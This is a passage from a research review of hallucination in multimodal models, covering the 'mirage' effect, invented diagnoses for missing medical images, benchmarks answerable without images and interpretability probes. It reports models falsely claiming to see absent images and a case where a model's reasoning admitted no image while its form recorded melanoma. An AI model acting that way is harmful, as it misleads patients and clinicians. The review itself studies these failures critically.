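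GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and their variants confidently described images they had not been given in over 60% of cases on average. Gemini 3 Pro reported a Texas licence plate number, BYR 3342, and counted ninety-eight people in a crowd. Asked what tissue was on a slide, GPT-5 named kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 named heart muscle, and each described the cell structures that such a slide would show. Gemini 3 Pro identified a newspaper as Spanish at one reasoning setting and Chinese at another.

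Asadi and colleagues call this the mirage effect and define it as describing nonexistent visual content without any sign of doubt. Their measurement is slightly different. They used GPT-5 to judge whether each answer mentioned a missing image or showed uncertainty, and they counted every answer that did neither as a mirage, whether or not it described an image. An answer that treated the question as general knowledge would therefore count, although they reduced this risk by adding "Answer based on the image" to ambiguous questions. An invented description that showed uncertainty would not count. With 200 questions, a rate near 60% can vary by about seven points either way by chance, and the rate for one category is based on only ten answers.

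How often models respond as if they had seen a missing image also depends heavily on the prompt. Most models did so 90% to 100% of the time when Asadi and colleagues added an instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, a common instruction in vision tests. Models said the image was missing more often in consumer chat apps than through the interfaces programmers use, but adding a line such as "Number of attachments: 1" brought the apps to similar rates.

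Other researchers send a blank or unrelated image instead of omitting the image. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) reports mirage rates of 57.3% to 75.0% across 14 models tested this way. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports rates of 45.0% to 88.2% for ten models before any corrective training. Its judge compared each answer with a caption of the image the model had received, and the developers checked the judge against 420 human labels, so this measure is closer to the definition than Phantom-0's. However, some of the substituted images were the same kind as the originals, such as a different scan, and a model may be unable to tell that a scan belongs to someone else.

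Asadi and colleagues attribute the effect to training on images and text together. If established, this would be direct evidence that adding a modality creates a new way to hallucinate. But all the systems they name in the Phantom-0 test accept images, so the test doesn't compare them with a text-only model. They also report that newer versions of a model sometimes have higher rates than older ones, but both versions accept images. They acknowledge that they inferred the mechanism, and they call for controlled training experiments.

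### Whether a mirage is a hallucination

Asadi and colleagues use "hallucination" for cases where the model has otherwise understood the task but adds unsupported details to its response, such as an invented citation in an essay or an extra object in a real photograph. In a mirage, the model wrongly proceeds as if it had an image and bases the rest of the conversation on it. They add that a mirage need not contain anything false about the world. For example, if a model claims that a missing X-ray shows pneumonia, the patient may still have pneumonia.

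If a hallucination is any statement that the input doesn't support, correctness doesn't distinguish mirages from hallucinations. "The X-ray shows pneumonia" has no support if there is no X-ray, even if the patient has pneumonia. A mirage is then an extreme hallucination, in which the model invents every visual detail. Blank images also make it hard to tell misunderstanding the situation apart from adding details. A model that describes a lung when given a plain white picture has received an image, and its description contradicts that image.

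A separate name is still useful in practice because a program can check for a missing attachment before the model answers, while no check that simple would catch an invented bicycle in a real photograph. The user's question also contributes to a mirage. Asking which fracture is visible implies that there is an X-ray, and a model that goes along with this behaves much like the models that accepted false premises in UniHall's sycophancy questions.

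### Invented diagnoses

Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe a medical image that was not provided and give a final diagnosis. They repeated the request 200 times for each of five kinds of image: chest X-rays, brain MRIs, heart tracings, pathology slides and photographs of a skin mole. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most common answers, but diseases outnumbered them overall. Many of the diseases were urgent, including melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment.

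The result comes from one model, which was told that there was one attachment. The request for a "final diagnosis" also suggested that there was something to diagnose. People who have a brain scan are more likely than average to be ill, so a model that guessed accurately would often name a disease. Asadi and colleagues don't report how often that would be, so it is difficult to say how far the answers lean towards disease. On Phantom-0, with no request for a diagnosis, GPT-5 reported a missing chest X-ray as clear.

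Vohra (2026), in *Hearsay*, gave newer models nearly the same prompt, asking about chest X-rays, brain MRIs and skin moles. The patient was described by one of 12 combinations of age, sex and race, or not described at all. Each model answered every version 100 times, for a total of 11,700 answers. The models had to fill in a form with separate fields for whether an image was present, the diagnosis (which could be left empty) and the reasoning.

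*CMU Study Shows LLMs May Invent Information When Missing Key Data* (Sapio, 2026) reports that models invented a diagnosis in 18% of answers overall and refused in 82%, but the rates differed widely between models. According to the published breakdown, GPT-5.4 invented a diagnosis in roughly half of its answers, Claude Opus 4.7 in about 4% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in under 1%. GPT-5.4 did so at least once for each of the 36 combinations of patient and image, and Claude for six of them. Vohra warns against comparing these rates with earlier ones because the form itself may change what models do. Still, the Claude and Gemini results show that a model can accept images and usually decline to diagnose when one is missing, even if the prompt wrongly says it is attached.

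How the patient was described strongly affected the answers. Claude always declined to diagnose the mole when told nothing about the patient, but it diagnosed melanoma in 94 of 100 answers when the patient was described as a 65-year-old white man. GPT-5.4 named sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, for 77% of the missing X-rays of 32-year-old Black patients. Not all the invented findings were alarming, since GPT-5.4 most often called younger patients' moles benign.

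Vohra notes that melanoma is more common in older white men, and sarcoidosis in Black adults in the United States, so his data cannot distinguish bias in the training text from a reasonable use of disease statistics. These statistics could explain why the diagnoses differ between groups, but they hardly justify Claude's near-certainty. Sapio cites a cancer centre's estimate that fewer than one mole in 10,000 becomes melanoma.

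Claude's melanoma answers also show a weakness in the usual way of counting mirages. In 62 of the 94, Claude acknowledged in its reasoning that there was no image but still entered melanoma in the diagnosis field. A judge that read only the reasoning would count these answers as honest, even though a hospital program that read only the diagnosis field would record a cancer. Claude also marked an image as present on all 100 forms, including the six without a diagnosis.

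A small change in wording can remove the effect. When Vohra replaced "skin mole" with "skin lesion", Claude declined all 100 times. When he made the same change in a prompt about a 65-year-old woman described as brown, GPT-5.4 gave its most common diagnosis, a harmless growth, about as often (62% and 65%). A test with one wording per topic could therefore miss a serious failure in one model and measure it correctly in another.

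### Solving a test without its images

Asadi and colleagues report that models claim to see absent images and often answer benchmark questions correctly without the images. Either can happen without the other. A model could say that it has no image and then correctly choose the most likely option, which would show that the question can be answered from the text alone. When asked about a slide that did not exist, GPT-5 and Claude claimed to see different tissues, although the question had no correct answer.

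The two sets of figures also come from different tests. Phantom-0 has no correct answers, so it can't measure accuracy. The multiple-choice prompts included the instruction that models "MUST select exactly one answer", so accuracy on them can't show how often a model would claim to see an image if it could decline. The usual right-or-wrong grading would also favour guessing over saying that the image is missing.

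Asadi and colleagues tested four models on six benchmarks, with and without the images or video frames. They define a mirage score as

mirage score = accuracy without images ÷ accuracy with images

The models' average scores were 70% to 80%. Scores on individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical benchmarks towards the top of that range.

This ratio gives models credit for luck. Suppose that a model gets 80% of four-option questions right with images and 60% without. Its mirage score is 75%. But blind guessing would get 25%, so a fairer measure is

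share of above-chance accuracy kept = (accuracy without images − chance) ÷ (accuracy with images − chance)

which gives 35 ÷ 55, or 64%. The correction is larger for yes-or-no questions, which make up the whole of the radiology test VQA-RAD as Asadi and colleagues used it. A model that scored 75% with images and tossed a coin without them would have a mirage score of 67%, although it had kept none of its real ability.

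Asadi and colleagues published enough detail to make the correction for three of the benchmarks: MMMU-Pro (30 academic subjects), MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) and MicroVQA (microscopy). The table assumes the numbers of answer options they list, four for MMMU-Pro and five for the other two.

| Benchmark | Model | With images | Without images | Mirage score | Above-chance accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
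| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 76.0 | 47.9 | 63 | 45 |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0 | 49.6 | 73 | 57 |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0 | 44.6 | 55 | 35 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 65.5 | 43.9 | 67 | 52 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9 | 49.2 | 75 | 64 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8 | 37.9 | 49 | 31 |
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 61.5 | 43.8 | 71 | 57 |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5 | 44.9 | 71 | 57 |
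| MicroVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8 | 32.1 | 47 | 25 |

The mirage score averages 63%, and the corrected figure averages 47%. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy with images and the lowest without them on all three benchmarks, so it also gained the most from images. Two of its results contradict a central claim in *Mirage*, that every model's accuracy without images exceeded the accuracy it gained from them. On MicroVQA, Gemini 3 Pro scored 32.1% without images and gained 36.7 points with them. On MedXpertQA-MM, it scored 37.9% without images and gained 39.9 points with them.

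All nine results are still 12 to 29 points above chance, far too much to be luck. Some of this gap is legitimate, because a medical question may describe the patient's symptoms as well as refer to a scan. Some may come from questions that leaked into the training data, or from patterns in how people and language models write wrong options. The problem also affects video, since Qwen3-Omni did well on SVHalluc's questions about visible events without receiving the video.

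Asadi and colleagues tested how well a model could score by relying on such habits. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model that cannot process images, on 100,000 questions and their answers from ReXVQA, a multiple-choice test about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On held-out questions, the model beat every leading multimodal model they compared it with, and radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also wrote explanations that read as if it had examined an X-ray.

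The small model learned patterns linking ReXVQA's questions to their answers, from far more practice than radiologists get, without learning to diagnose anything from an X-ray. This is strong evidence that a high score on ReXVQA doesn't establish an ability to read X-rays. It is much weaker evidence about how the leading multimodal models reach their answers, because they may not have learned the same patterns. The small model's explanations also show that a model can learn to write as if it sees an image without any visual training, which weakens the idea that mirages must come from combining images and text.

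### Telling the model to guess

To find questions that can be answered without the image, test developers often tell a model that the image is missing and ask for its best guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this with leaving the image out without telling the model. GPT-5.1 did worse on all three benchmarks when asked to guess. It did worse in 23 of MMMU-Pro's 30 subjects, better in five and equally well in two. If the subjects were independent, chance would produce a split this uneven less than once in a thousand times.

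Asadi and colleagues infer that the model works in two different ways. When told to guess, it reasons cautiously from the question. When it behaves as if an image were present, it also draws on hidden patterns in the benchmark. A simpler explanation is that the added instruction, which also asked for a written reason, made GPT-5.1 hedge or decline more often, which lost it points. Comparing only the questions it gave a definite answer to would help separate these explanations. Either way, asking a model to guess will not identify every question it can answer without the image.

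Their remedy, B-Clean, first has each model in a comparison answer the whole benchmark without images and without being told that they are missing. The researchers then delete every question that any of the models got right, and test all the models with images on the rest. With GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, this left 23% to 26% of the questions on the three benchmarks.

Much of that deletion could be due to luck. If three models guessed independently and at random among four options, at least one would be right on 58% of the questions (1 − 0.75³). With five options, the figure is 49%. B-Clean deletes these correctly guessed questions along with those that models can solve from text, and it deletes more as more models are compared.

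The deletions also push scores down. The model answered every remaining question incorrectly from the text alone, so if it can't read the image and gives the same answers again, it gets no points. This may be why GPT-5.1 scored only 15.4% on the cleaned MicroVQA, below the 20% expected from random guessing among five options. A model that declines to answer without images has an advantage, because B-Clean can't identify and remove the questions it would guess correctly.

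Asadi and colleagues warn that the cleaned scores are useful only for comparing the models used in the cleaning. They report that rankings changed on two of the three benchmarks, with GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapping second and third place on both. The two models were at most two points apart on the cleaned tests, a gap that could be due to chance. Gemini 3 Pro came first on all three benchmarks before and after cleaning.

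### Looking for mirages inside the model

*Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) proposes that two processes produce mirages. In the first, called textual bias, the model works out an answer from the question alone. In the second, called the spurious image, it forms an internal representation of visual content that isn't there and answers from that. If this is right, rewriting benchmark questions to remove clues would address only textual bias.

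Ben-Levi and colleagues tested two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-32B-VL, on VQA-RAD, MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA. GPT-4o-mini wrote four rewordings of each question, and the models answered every version with and without the image. The researchers labelled an answer given with the image as mirage-like if the model chose the same answer without the image and used very similar words. They labelled it as not mirage-like if, without the image, the model answered that it couldn't tell. They then looked for questions where one wording produced a mirage-like answer and another did not. The two wordings share the same image and have nearly the same text, so a difference in topic cannot explain the difference in behaviour.

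A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a label from a model's internal vectors. Ben-Levi and colleagues trained simple probes on these pairs, using vectors recorded while the model had the image. On VQA-RAD, where guessing would give 50%, the probes were right 75% of the time for Ovis and 72% for Qwen, compared with 62% and 59% for a classifier given only the words of the answers. On the other two benchmarks, the probes scored 57% to 68% and the word-based classifier 45% to 67%. The weakest comparison is for Ovis on MedXpertQA, where the probe had only 18 training examples and scored about one point higher than the word-based classifier.

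Another probe, which used the difference between the vectors with and without the image, reached 97% and 96% on VQA-RAD. These scores may mostly reflect how the researchers defined the labels, because the labels also come from comparing the model's behaviour with and without the image.

The labels are also uncertain. A model that gives the same answer with and without an X-ray may have ignored the X-ray, or it may have used the X-ray, which confirmed the likely answer. Ben-Levi and colleagues call their labels a heuristic and their findings correlational.

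Their evidence for two processes comes from differences between the benchmarks. They measured how much a question's text helps a model towards the right answer:

PHI = log p(correct answer | question) − log p(correct answer | "What is the answer?")

A positive value means that the question raises the probability of the correct answer even without an image. For Ovis, the average was 1.20 on MMMU-Pro and 0.30 on MedXpertQA, but −0.41 on VQA-RAD. If the logarithms are natural, the text typically multiplies the probability by about 3.3 on MMMU-Pro and cuts it by a third on VQA-RAD. Ben-Levi and colleagues conclude that models can exploit little of the text in VQA-RAD, so their mirages there mostly involve spurious images, while mirages on the other benchmarks involve both spurious images and use of the text, and are harder to detect with a probe.

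GPT-5-mini's ratings of the questions seem to support this, though the VQA-RAD figure reflects the benchmark more than the mirages. The model rated 98% of the VQA-RAD questions with mirage-like answers as needing the image, compared with 58% for MMMU-Pro and 50% for MedXpertQA, but it also rated 99% of the VQA-RAD questions without mirage-like answers that way. When Ben-Levi and colleagues trained probes only on questions that needed the image, or only on those that did not, accuracy stayed between 58% and 61%. Separating the two processes cleanly should have raised it. They also found no sign of mirages in the vision encoder or the adapter, so if spurious images exist, they probably form inside the language model. A more direct test would be to change the suspected internal vectors and see whether mirages stop.

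Other results suggest that models can detect missing evidence and still answer. *Out of Sight, Not Out of Clues* (2026) reports that models tested on TRAPSBench, a set of synthetic physics videos, internally represented the need to abstain without saying so. Claude's melanoma forms show a similar split between the reasoning and the diagnosis. If this is common, some mirages result from how a model produces its answer after detecting the problem, and better perception alone would not prevent them.

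### Missing inputs in deployed systems

For *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report for GPT-5.2, OpenAI removed all the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts, and measured how often its models attempted an answer. It ran the test with strict answer-format rules, such as "Only output an integer", and with more lenient ones.

| Measure | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
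|---|---|---|
| Missing image, strict output rules | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Missing image, lenient output rules | 34.1% | 54.0% |
| Deceptive answers in real use | 7.7% | 1.6% |

OpenAI attributes part of the increase to GPT-5.2 following instructions more closely. A model told to write only an integer can't report a missing chart without breaking that rule. This explanation fits the large difference between GPT-5.2's two results, but the rate still rose by 20 points under the lenient rules. Both models take images, so adding vision cannot have caused the increase. The rate also rose while OpenAI's broader measure of deception in real use fell, so a general improvement in honesty does not guarantee better behaviour when an input is missing.

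Phantom-0's judge would probably count both a bare integer and a detailed description of a chart as mirages, because neither mentions the missing image. But only a model that describes the chart explicitly and falsely claims to see it. The CharXiv figures are therefore best read as the rate at which models fail to abstain.

Even an intact recording can have stretches with no speech, because people pause. *Careless Whisper*, a peer-reviewed 2024 study by Allison Koenecke and colleagues, tested OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper on about 13,000 audio segments from speakers who included people with aphasia, a disorder that makes it harder to produce speech, and a comparison group. Roughly 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said. Of these invented passages, 38% included content the study classed as harmful, such as violence, false associations or false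 claims of authority. Invented passages were more common for speakers whose recordings had longer stretches without speech, which suggests that Whisper sometimes fills a gap with likely text.

The 1% rate is not comparable with mirage rates above 60%, because these recordings contained real speech, while Phantom-0 supplied no image. An invented sentence in a transcript may be harder to catch than a description of a missing picture, because someone who forgot to attach an X-ray can check the message they sent, but a reader of the transcript would have to listen to the recording again.

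## Conflicting images and sounds, traced inside the model

When a model gives a wrong answer about a sound, it may have failed to register the soundtrack, or it may have registered it but answered from the picture. To tell which happened, researchers have to examine the intermediate vectors that the model computes. They can do this only with open models, whose developers release the trained parameters.

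### Videos with swapped soundtracks

Selvakumar and colleagues took their clips from AudioCaps, a collection of YouTube videos with human-written descriptions of their sounds. GPT-4.1 described the images, and the researchers corrected its descriptions where necessary. A program then compared the two sets of descriptions by meaning and matched each video with a soundtrack that did not fit it. The researchers kept 250 of the most dissimilar pairs and 250 videos with their original sound. In one swapped video, a bird sits on a wire while a man talks over running water.

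Their main model was Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, a small omni-modal model. They asked it to describe the picture and sound in each video. A separate language model then compared each caption with the reference descriptions and gave it one score for the picture and one for the sound, called audio fidelity. Audio fidelity was 60% on the original videos and 23% on the swapped ones.

Fidelity counts omissions as well as inventions, so it is not a hallucination rate. In the examples in the judge's instructions, a caption that mentions a crying baby but misses a man's laugh gets 0.5, while one that describes a car engine correctly but adds an imaginary wind gets 0.8. Since missing a sound can lower the score more than inventing one, the fall to 23% doesn't show how many more sounds the model invented. The scores do seem to reflect human judgement. On 200 captions, they had a rank correlation of 0.82 with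 people's ratings, although those people also worked from the written references and did not watch the videos.

The 60% probably overstates how well the model recognizes sounds. In an ordinary video, a model can get credit for mentioning an engine because the picture shows a car, even if it doesn't use the soundtrack. Swapping the soundtrack makes such guesses wrong, so part of the drop comes from losing them rather than from the picture interfering with sound recognition.

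### Reading words from internal vectors

In each layer, attention weights that add up to 1 set how much each earlier position contributes. While Qwen2.5-Omni generated its captions, 40% to 50% of the attention in the earliest layers went to the sound. After about the sixth layer, that share dropped to almost nothing. The video's share grew to between 20% and 40% in layers 15 to 30, and most of the remaining attention went to the text of the question.

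These weights show where a layer drew from, but not what it found there. To see what the vectors for the sound contained, Selvakumar and colleagues used a technique called the logit lens. A language model gets its final token scores by multiplying the last layer's vector, h, by a large matrix, W:

scores = W·h

The logit lens applies the same matrix to a vector from an earlier layer or another position, as if the model were producing its next word there. The token with the highest score roughly indicates what that vector represents.

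At the soundtrack positions, mainly in the last five layers, the lens produced words such as "drill", "engine", "horse" and "keyboard", some of them in Chinese. The words named sources of sound more often than actions such as "drilling", and rarely named qualities such as "light music". The judge scored their coverage of the reference sounds at 61.4%.

The 61.4% and 23% figures come from different procedures, so subtracting one from the other does not give the share of sounds that the model registered but left out. The 61.4% measures whether the right sounds turn up somewhere in words collected from many positions, which gives the model many chances to name them. The 23% is a score for one finished caption, with points taken off for invented sounds. Selvakumar and colleagues do not state which videos the 61.4% covers. If it includes the original videos, some of the words could have come from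 the picture, because positions for sound can draw on earlier positions for video frames.

The supplement is clearer about the videos. On swapped videos, MiniCPM-o 2.6 scored 75.4% by the lens and 22.1% for its captions, while VideoLLaMA 2.1 scored 59.9% and 34.1%. The lens and caption scores are still calculated differently, so the gaps between them are also too rough to show what share of the sounds went unused, but they make it unlikely that the models registered none of the sounds.

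### Blocking attention to the picture

Attention knockout tests whether a connection matters by cutting it. Just before a layer turns its attention scores into weights, researchers set the scores for certain positions, such as those of the picture, to minus infinity, which makes those weights zero. The picture stays in the input, but that layer can no longer use it directly when producing the words of the answer. Selvakumar and colleagues cut connections in nine neighbouring layers at a time and asked the model separately what was visible and what was audible. The table gives the approximate changes in fidelity where the cut had the most effect.

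| Videos | Question | Sound blocked | Picture blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | What do you see? | No clear change | 10% lower |
| Original | What do you hear? | 10% lower | 10% lower |
| Swapped | What do you see? | No clear change | 40% lower |
| Swapped | What do you hear? | Up to 50% lower | 50% higher |

The last figure is the most informative in the study. Cutting the connection to the picture adds no information about the soundtrack, so if the model then describes the sound better, it must already have had the information it needed, and the picture was interfering with its use of the sound. Similarly, when Leng and colleagues blurred the silent hammer, false reports of hammering became less likely.

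However, part of the gain may come from the model no longer inventing the noise of a helicopter it can't see, which raises the judge's score even if the caption names no more real sounds. The size of the recovery is also uncertain. Selvakumar and colleagues describe the recovered score as close to the level for ordinary videos, but a 50% gain on a score of 23% would reach only about 35%. The starting score may have been higher than 23% in this test, because the question asked about sound alone.

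Blocking the sound had its largest effect in the deepest layers, where attention from the caption's words to the sound was almost zero. Small attention weights can therefore matter a great deal, and a reader looking only at those weights would have wrongly concluded that the sound had no influence there. On the original videos, blocking the sound caused a drop of only 10%, which supports the suspicion that the model was guessing many of those sounds from the picture.

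The main result held in two other models. Blocking the picture made VideoLLaMA 2.1 far better at describing swapped soundtracks, and MiniCPM-o 2.6 improved by less. MiniCPM-o also described the original soundtracks better with the picture blocked, so in that model the picture interfered even when it matched the sound.

The video helped slightly on a milder test, though. On the AVHBench questions about whether something visible is making a sound, Selvakumar and colleagues measured 75.6% accuracy with both inputs and 73.0% without the video.

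### A habit from before the model could hear

Developers often build audio-visual models by adding an audio encoder to an existing vision-language model. Selvakumar and colleagues therefore tested whether Qwen2.5-Omni still behaved like Qwen2.5-VL, the vision-language model they treat as its base. Qwen2.5-Omni first described the audio in each video. For every word of its answer, the researchers then gave Qwen2.5-VL the video without sound, the same instruction and the answer up to that point, and checked how highly it ranked the word Qwen2.5-Omni had produced next.

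Of the words that described sounds, 66% were Qwen2.5-VL's first choice and another 19% were its second or third, so a model without access to the soundtrack could have predicted 85% of them. InternOmni, which is based on the vision-language model InternVL, gave a similar result. InternVL's first choice matched 71% of InternOmni's words for sounds, and only 10% fell outside InternVL's top three.

One video with a swapped soundtrack shows a helicopter flying over a city, while the audio contains a baby crying and a child speaking. Qwen2.5-Omni reported a helicopter and called its sound "clear and distinct". Qwen2.5-VL would have chosen the same words. Qwen2.5-Omni also mentioned a child speaking, and the two models' word choices differed there, as one would expect if that detail came from the soundtrack.

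The percentages probably exaggerate how little the model used the audio. Half of the videos had their own soundtracks, and for those, a model that used the audio perfectly would often choose the same words as one guessing from the picture. Qwen2.5-VL also had the earlier words of the answer, and once those mention a child, the next words are easy to predict. Results for only the videos with swapped soundtracks, and for only the first word of each sound, would give a better test. Selvakumar and colleagues say only that the bias could come from the base model or from training data dominated by images.

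If they are right, Qwen2.5-VL would also have invented the helicopter's noise if asked what it heard. This counts against the idea that adding sound made hallucination worse, because training on sound would only have failed to correct an existing tendency.

### Questions that contain a false detail

A model's input can also conflict with the wording of a question. Nguyen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Senses Wide Shut*, tested this with 500 film clips of one to five minutes. One question asks for the colour of a woman's dress and describes the moment when a man in a suit turns to a younger man in a maroon polo shirt. A second version changes only the shirt's colour to blue, which is false. Another pair does the same for sound, for example by describing a delicate string melody as a loud drumbeat.

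A language model wrote all 2,000 questions, and the researchers checked each one against its clip and rewrote 63. Each question has four possible answers and two further options, one for reporting that a visual detail in the question is wrong and one for reporting that an audio detail is wrong. The table shows how often some of the nine models chose the right option.

| Model | True question, vision | True question, sound | False visual detail | False audio detail |
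|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniVinci | 75.4 | 71.4 | 6.6 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 64.4 | 69.0 | 16.0 | 0.6 |
| Video-SALMONN-2 | 69.8 | 66.6 | 16.2 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 40.6 | 46.6 | 72.8 | 23.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.2 | 53.8 | 94.0 | 48.6 |

Seven of the eight open models almost always accepted the false detail. Qwen3-Omni and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught far more false details, but they also rejected many true ones, so they got only about half of the ordinary questions right. All nine models caught false details about sound less often than false visual ones. Nguyen and colleagues caution that the sound details may be harder to check because they are more abstract, such as a style of music rather than a colour.

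Accepting a false detail is not quite the same as hallucinating. The woman's dress is red whatever the young man is wearing, so a model that answers "red" is right about the dress and has only failed to challenge the false claim.

Nguyen and colleagues describe the failure as resistant to prompting, which is true of most of the models but not all. Warning Qwen2.5-Omni that a detail might be wrong raised the share of false visual details it caught from 16.0% to 40.8%, and lowered its score on the true questions by only about six points. The same warning raised Baichuan-Omni-1.5's score on false sounds from 0.6% to 19.0%. These models could evidently use more of their visual and audio input than they did by default. Other prompts were less useful. When asked to judge a detail as true or false and explain why, OmniVinci rejected 86.8% of the false visual details but also about 78% of the true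 ones.

The researchers also tested the effect of an extra input directly by removing the soundtrack from the questions about false visual details. Without it, three of the eight open models caught 5 to 6 points more of these details, four changed by two points or less, and MiniCPM-o 2.6 got worse by 4.4 points. Removing the video from the questions about false sounds helped Qwen3-Omni catch 14.4 points more of them, but most of the other models caught hardly any with or without it. Adding an input therefore hurt some models and helped at least one.

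### Whether the models had registered the false detail

To test whether models notice false details in questions, Nguyen and colleagues trained probes to predict from a model's internal vectors whether a question contained one. For visual details, the probes were right 83% to 86% of the time in six models that rarely rejected anything. This is weaker evidence that the models had noticed than it appears, because the probes trained on two true questions for every false one, and a probe that always answered "true" would be right 67% of the time.

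The wording of the questions is a bigger problem. A swapped detail may fit badly with the rest of the sentence, and a simple word-counting classifier without access to the film classified 73% of the questions correctly for vision and 71% for sound. Nguyen and colleagues therefore removed from the vectors whatever predicted the question's text and trained new probes on the remainder, using equal numbers of true and false questions. Accuracy was then 77% to 81% for vision and 65% to 70% for sound, excluding Baichuan-Omni-1.5.

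For vision, then, the vectors seem to contain somewhat more than the wording gives away, by three to seven points. For sound, every one of these seven models did worse than the word counts, so the result doesn't establish that they had registered the false sounds at all. (Baichuan's probes scored nearly 100% from its second layer. Since the true and false versions of a question share the same clip, that probably reflects some quirk of the setup.)

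The signal also weakens by the last layer. In six of the models, a probe for false details of either kind was right 70% to 72% of the time at its best layer and 63% to 65% at the last one. A trace of it remains in how the models ranked the answer options. For the seven models that rarely rejected anything, the correct objection was the second choice on 23% of all the false questions, compared with about 17% if the options were ranked at random.

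Nguyen and colleagues also used this signal to try to improve the models' answers. They trained a small network on 500 of the questions to detect false details from the internal vectors, then used its output to raise the scores of the two objection options. Averaged over true and false questions, accuracy across the eight open models rose from 38% to 53%. The gain was still about 10 points when they limited the loss on true questions to three points. The vectors therefore contained information that could have improved the answers. But the network used unfiltered vectors, which also carried information about the questions' wording, so part of the improvement may have come from detecting awkward phrasing rather than from information about the film.

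In the same study, the logit lens gave the correct option a probability near zero at every layer in three of the models, including OmniVinci, even for the ordinary questions that OmniVinci answered well. A near-zero reading can therefore mean that the model stores the information in a form the lens doesn't pick up.

### Where errors about still pictures begin

Evidence from a still image can get lost in fewer places, so researchers have tried to test each part of the model separately. *A Comprehensive Analysis for Visual Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2025) did this with LLaVA, an early open model that combines the vision encoder CLIP, a small adapter and the language model Vicuna.

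To isolate the language model, they replaced each picture with a written list of what it contained and asked the same yes-or-no questions.

| Questions | 7B model, picture | 7B model, text | 13B model, picture | 13B model, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects (POPE, adversarial) | 85.1 | 99.7 | 84.3 | 99.3 |
| Attributes | 64.7 | 68.3 | 56.0 | 75.4 |
| Relations | 67.6 | 63.2 | 56.4 | 84.3 |

Jing and colleagues conclude that the language model is reliable when it receives correct information, and that most hallucination must start earlier. For objects, though, the test is very easy, because the model only has to find a word such as "chair" in a list. The list also comes from the same annotations as POPE's answers, so annotation mistakes count as correct. For relations, the smaller model did worse with the text than with the picture, so at least some of its errors arise in the language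 model itself.

In a test of the encoder, CLIP chose between a true and a false statement about each picture, where guessing would give 50%. It was right 83% to 87% of the time for objects but only 62% for attributes and 60% for relations. Fine details are therefore the most likely to be missing from the start. But the larger LLaVA, which receives images only through CLIP, scored 91% on POPE's random version, where CLIP scored 83%, so the encoder's vectors must contain more information than CLIP's own matching score captures.

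Other work supports a link between the encoder and hallucination. *Diving into Mitigating Hallucinations from a Vision Perspective for Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) compares the probabilities that models assign to true and false descriptions in ten categories of error, and reports that the choice of encoder makes a significant difference. CLIP, which was trained to match pictures to captions, captures fine detail less well than vision-focused encoders such as DINOv2.

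LLaVA's adapter seems to lose little information about the picture. Jing and colleagues trained simple classifiers to name a picture's subject from the vectors before and after the adapter, and accuracy fell by at most about one point on three standard image collections. They also found that the adapted vectors point in almost entirely different directions from those for the matching captions, with a cosine similarity of 0.03 to 0.06, where 1 would mean the same direction. They suggest that this poor alignment is one cause of hallucination. But LLaVA answers most of POPE's questions correctly with those same vectors, so a language model can learn to use picture vectors that don't resemble its word vectors, and poor alignment can't be a decisive cause.

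### The balance between picture and text

Evidence that survives the encoder and the adapter can still lose out to the language prior. Qin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MLLMs Hallucinate when Information Distribution Drifts in Synergy Heads*, looked for this in attention heads, the units within a layer that each compute their own set of attention weights. They ran each head with its normal input, with the text replaced by random noise, with the picture replaced, and with both replaced. Then they compared the outputs:

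picture's contribution = similarity(normal, text replaced) − similarity(normal, both replaced)

If keeping the picture brings the head's output much closer to normal, the head depends on the picture. Swapping the roles of picture and text shows how much the head depends on the text. Qin and colleagues use the term "synergy heads" for heads that depend substantially on both.

In the mixed heads, the picture contributed less for hallucinated words than for correct ones (0.28 versus 0.43), and the text contributed more (0.62 versus 0.54). The picture's share of their combined contribution was therefore about 31% for hallucinated words, compared with 44% for correct ones. The shift also appeared when the researchers replaced the inputs with those from other examples instead of noise. The number of heads of each kind differed little between correct and hallucinated words.

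This pattern alone doesn't show that the model ignored available evidence. The same shift would occur if the encoder had missed an object, because the picture would then have little to contribute. To establish a cause, Qin and colleagues changed the balance by hand and scored the results on LLaVA-Bench, a test of general answer quality. Lowering the picture's share to 0.3 took 0.4 points off LLaVA-1.5's score of 72.5 and 1.2 points off Qwen2.5-VL's score of 76.8. Those losses are small, and the test doesn't count hallucinations, so the claim that reducing the picture's share causes hallucinations rests mostly on example replies. There is better evidence that increasing the picture's share helps, since doing so reduced invented objects in captions. Some errors remained however far the share was raised, and Qin and colleagues think the model had probably lost the relevant detail during encoding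 or soon after.

### When a readable answer proves little

The evidence from POPE that models fail to use what they know may be weaker than it first appears. *Encoded but Disconnected* (Zhang, 2026) applied the logit lens to the POPE questions that three open models got wrong. In 68% to 91% of these errors, the right answer ranked first at one or more of the middle layers.

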